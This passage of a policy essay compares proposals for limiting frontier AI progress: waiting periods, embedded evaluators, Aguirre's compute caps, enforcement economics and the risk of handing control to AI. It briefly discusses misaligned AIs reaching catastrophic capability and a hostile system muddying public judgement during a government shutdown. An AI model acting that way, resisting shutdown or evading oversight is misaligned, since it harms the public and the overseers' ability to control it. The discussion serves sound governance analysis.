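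The length of the wait would matter a great deal if AI ever builds its successors almost instantly. A 14-day wait would then allow 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. If each generation doubled some measure of ability, that measure could grow about 67-million-fold in a year with the 14-day wait and 16-fold with the 90-day wait. The shorter wait would therefore do little to limit AI. The longer one would slow it considerably, but AI could still leave people far behind within a few years.

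The evaluators may be the most valuable part of the plan. They would have nearly the same access as employees, as supervisors at some banks do, and could notice if a company submitted a weakened model for testing. OpenAI's proposal has no such evaluators, so the two plans would work better together.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the September version of the plan. He asked who should have the power to set the pace and whether the industry should police itself, and he noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Slowing a race does tend to benefit the leader. A law would partly address his objections, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January and their leaders support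 a bill, though the White House may resist.

### Aligned AIs that stay ahead

Boaz Barak hopes that aligned AIs can stay ahead of misaligned ones. As Mowshowitz summarises it, this lead would keep misaligned AIs too weak to endanger the world. They could still exist, as criminals do, but could not do irreparable damage.

A hypothetical example shows why he also needs a limit on the rate of progress. Suppose the most capable misaligned AI scores 40 on some scale and improves by 50 per cent a year. It could cause a catastrophe at 100, but better defences raise that threshold by 20 per cent a year. The AI reaches the threshold after about four years. If only the AI's progress slows, to 30 per cent a year, it takes more than eleven years. Slower progress in AI would probably slow the defenders too, but they would still have more time to repair old software and protect power stations, and much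 of that work doesn't require more capable AI.

People would need both this limit, which Barak doesn't know how to set, and a way to tell which systems were aligned, which brings back the problem of monitoring. If they chose wrongly, they would put a misaligned AI in charge of catching the others.

### Not building it

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes stopping earlier. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He expects that people could not control a system that was superhuman in all three, even if researchers solved alignment, because they could neither understand nor predict it. So he wants governments to prevent anyone from building one.

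They would do this mainly through hard caps on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. Governments could enforce the caps through the chip supply chain, much as in *AI 2040*, and through security features in the chips. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from lawsuits.

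According to the essay's website, *Keep The Future Human*, companies could still build systems such as narrow AI, "oracles" that only answer questions, and general AI at human level. People could still use AI to look for new medicines, for example. Aguirre also accepts that humanity might one day choose to build something more powerful, provided it does so deliberately and with a much better understanding of the risks.

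His plan is the clearest of the four about where to stop, but it was easier to adopt in March 2025 than it is now. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and companies sell general-purpose agents to anyone. Governments would have to take products away from people who depend on them. The limit on autonomy is also hard to enforce, because a customer can turn an oracle into an agent by connecting it to software that acts on its answers and asks it what to do next.

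### Would a limit last?

Altman and Brockman acknowledge two forces that would work against a limit. They value competition between companies because it helps prevent a concentration of power, and they think countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and OpenAI says that pausing its own training in September had "a real competitive cost". Investors may be more tolerant of delays than that suggests. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of its waiting period and delay. But six weeks is short, and shareholders might react very differently to a ten-year limit.

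A company that considers cheating will compare what it could gain with what it would lose if someone caught it. If cheating is worth *G*, inspectors detect it with probability *d*, and a company they catch loses the gain and pays a fine, the fine has to exceed

*G*(1 − *d*)/*d*

to make cheating unprofitable. For a gain of $50 billion, that is $50 billion if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and $200 billion if they catch a fifth. Few governments would impose a fine that could bankrupt one of their largest companies, so good inspection matters more than severe punishment. The power to shut down a training run would help too, because it takes away the gain.

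Rival states can get around an agreement by stealing from companies that keep it. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving itself, and American companies would feel unable to slow down even if their own models were going wrong. (Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.) If he is right, companies need good security before a good way to measure whether AI has passed the limit.

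More efficient training is a slower threat. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 46 in three years. Aguirre's caps would have to fall continually, until inspectors had to look for something the size of a small server room. OpenAI's yardstick, perplexity, keeps its meaning as training becomes more efficient, but inspectors can't see it from outside a building, as they can a power line or a delivery of chips.

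Whoever enforces the limit would become very powerful. An inspector who can halt any training run learns every company's secrets and can favour one company over the others. A government might exempt its own army and intelligence services, which would then have the most capable AI in the country and nobody to check it. To reduce this danger, the same limit should bind the enforcers, and several countries should inspect one another, as they do in *AI 2040*'s treaty. Each would then have a reason to expose the others' exemptions.

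Enforcement also has to work when it is most controversial. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that if a government took dramatic action to shut down AI, a hostile system could make it hard for people to tell whether the AI was dangerous or a government or company was abusing its power. If the first shutdown happened in a crisis, much of the public might side with the AI. Regular, small shutdowns in ordinary years would make a large one easier to recognise.

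### Is there a stable alternative to handover?

Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover he has seen is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. He believes most AI companies know that handover is unpopular and a poor solution, but have nothing better to offer than vague talk of democracy and the hope that wiser AIs will help find a solution.

One reply to Aguirre is that his exception, a ban on superintelligence, would need the same treaties and inspectors as the plans he rejects. It would also face rival states, stolen secrets and falling costs. But a ban has some advantages over a limit that keeps rising. Officials wouldn't have to decide every year whether the safeguards are good enough for the next step, and cheats couldn't get help from a superintelligence that already exists. If OpenAI's first limit were low enough, it would amount to Aguirre's ban, at least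 for a time.

A lower limit also gives others more time to stop a cheat before its AI becomes dangerous. If a cheat can double its AI's ability every six months, a limit at a quarter of the dangerous level leaves a year to notice and respond, while a limit at half that level leaves six months. AI that speeds up research would shorten both periods.

Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons offer some encouragement. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, despite rivalry, cheating and North Korea's withdrawal. But the treaty has lasted because governments and inspectors keep working at it, so it doesn't show that such an arrangement could maintain itself. Limits on AI may also be harder to maintain because, unlike enriching uranium, reaching a given level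 of AI capability has become six times cheaper every year.

A temporary limit may also be worth having. If a limit has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has an 81 per cent chance of lasting the two years that Amodei wants for alignment research, but only a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty. Mowshowitz could fairly ask what happens after the two years. If researchers have learned to align AI but it still outgrows human understanding, people will face the same choice about whether to hand over control, though the AI will be better aligned.

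His claim is convincing about the proposals that existed in December 2026, none of which combines a definite limit with an enforcer and a plan for what comes afterwards. It doesn't show that such a proposal is impossible. His own exception also wouldn't be enough to keep people in control. AI at the level of good human experts could replace most workers, advise every minister and let human skills disappear without becoming superintelligent.
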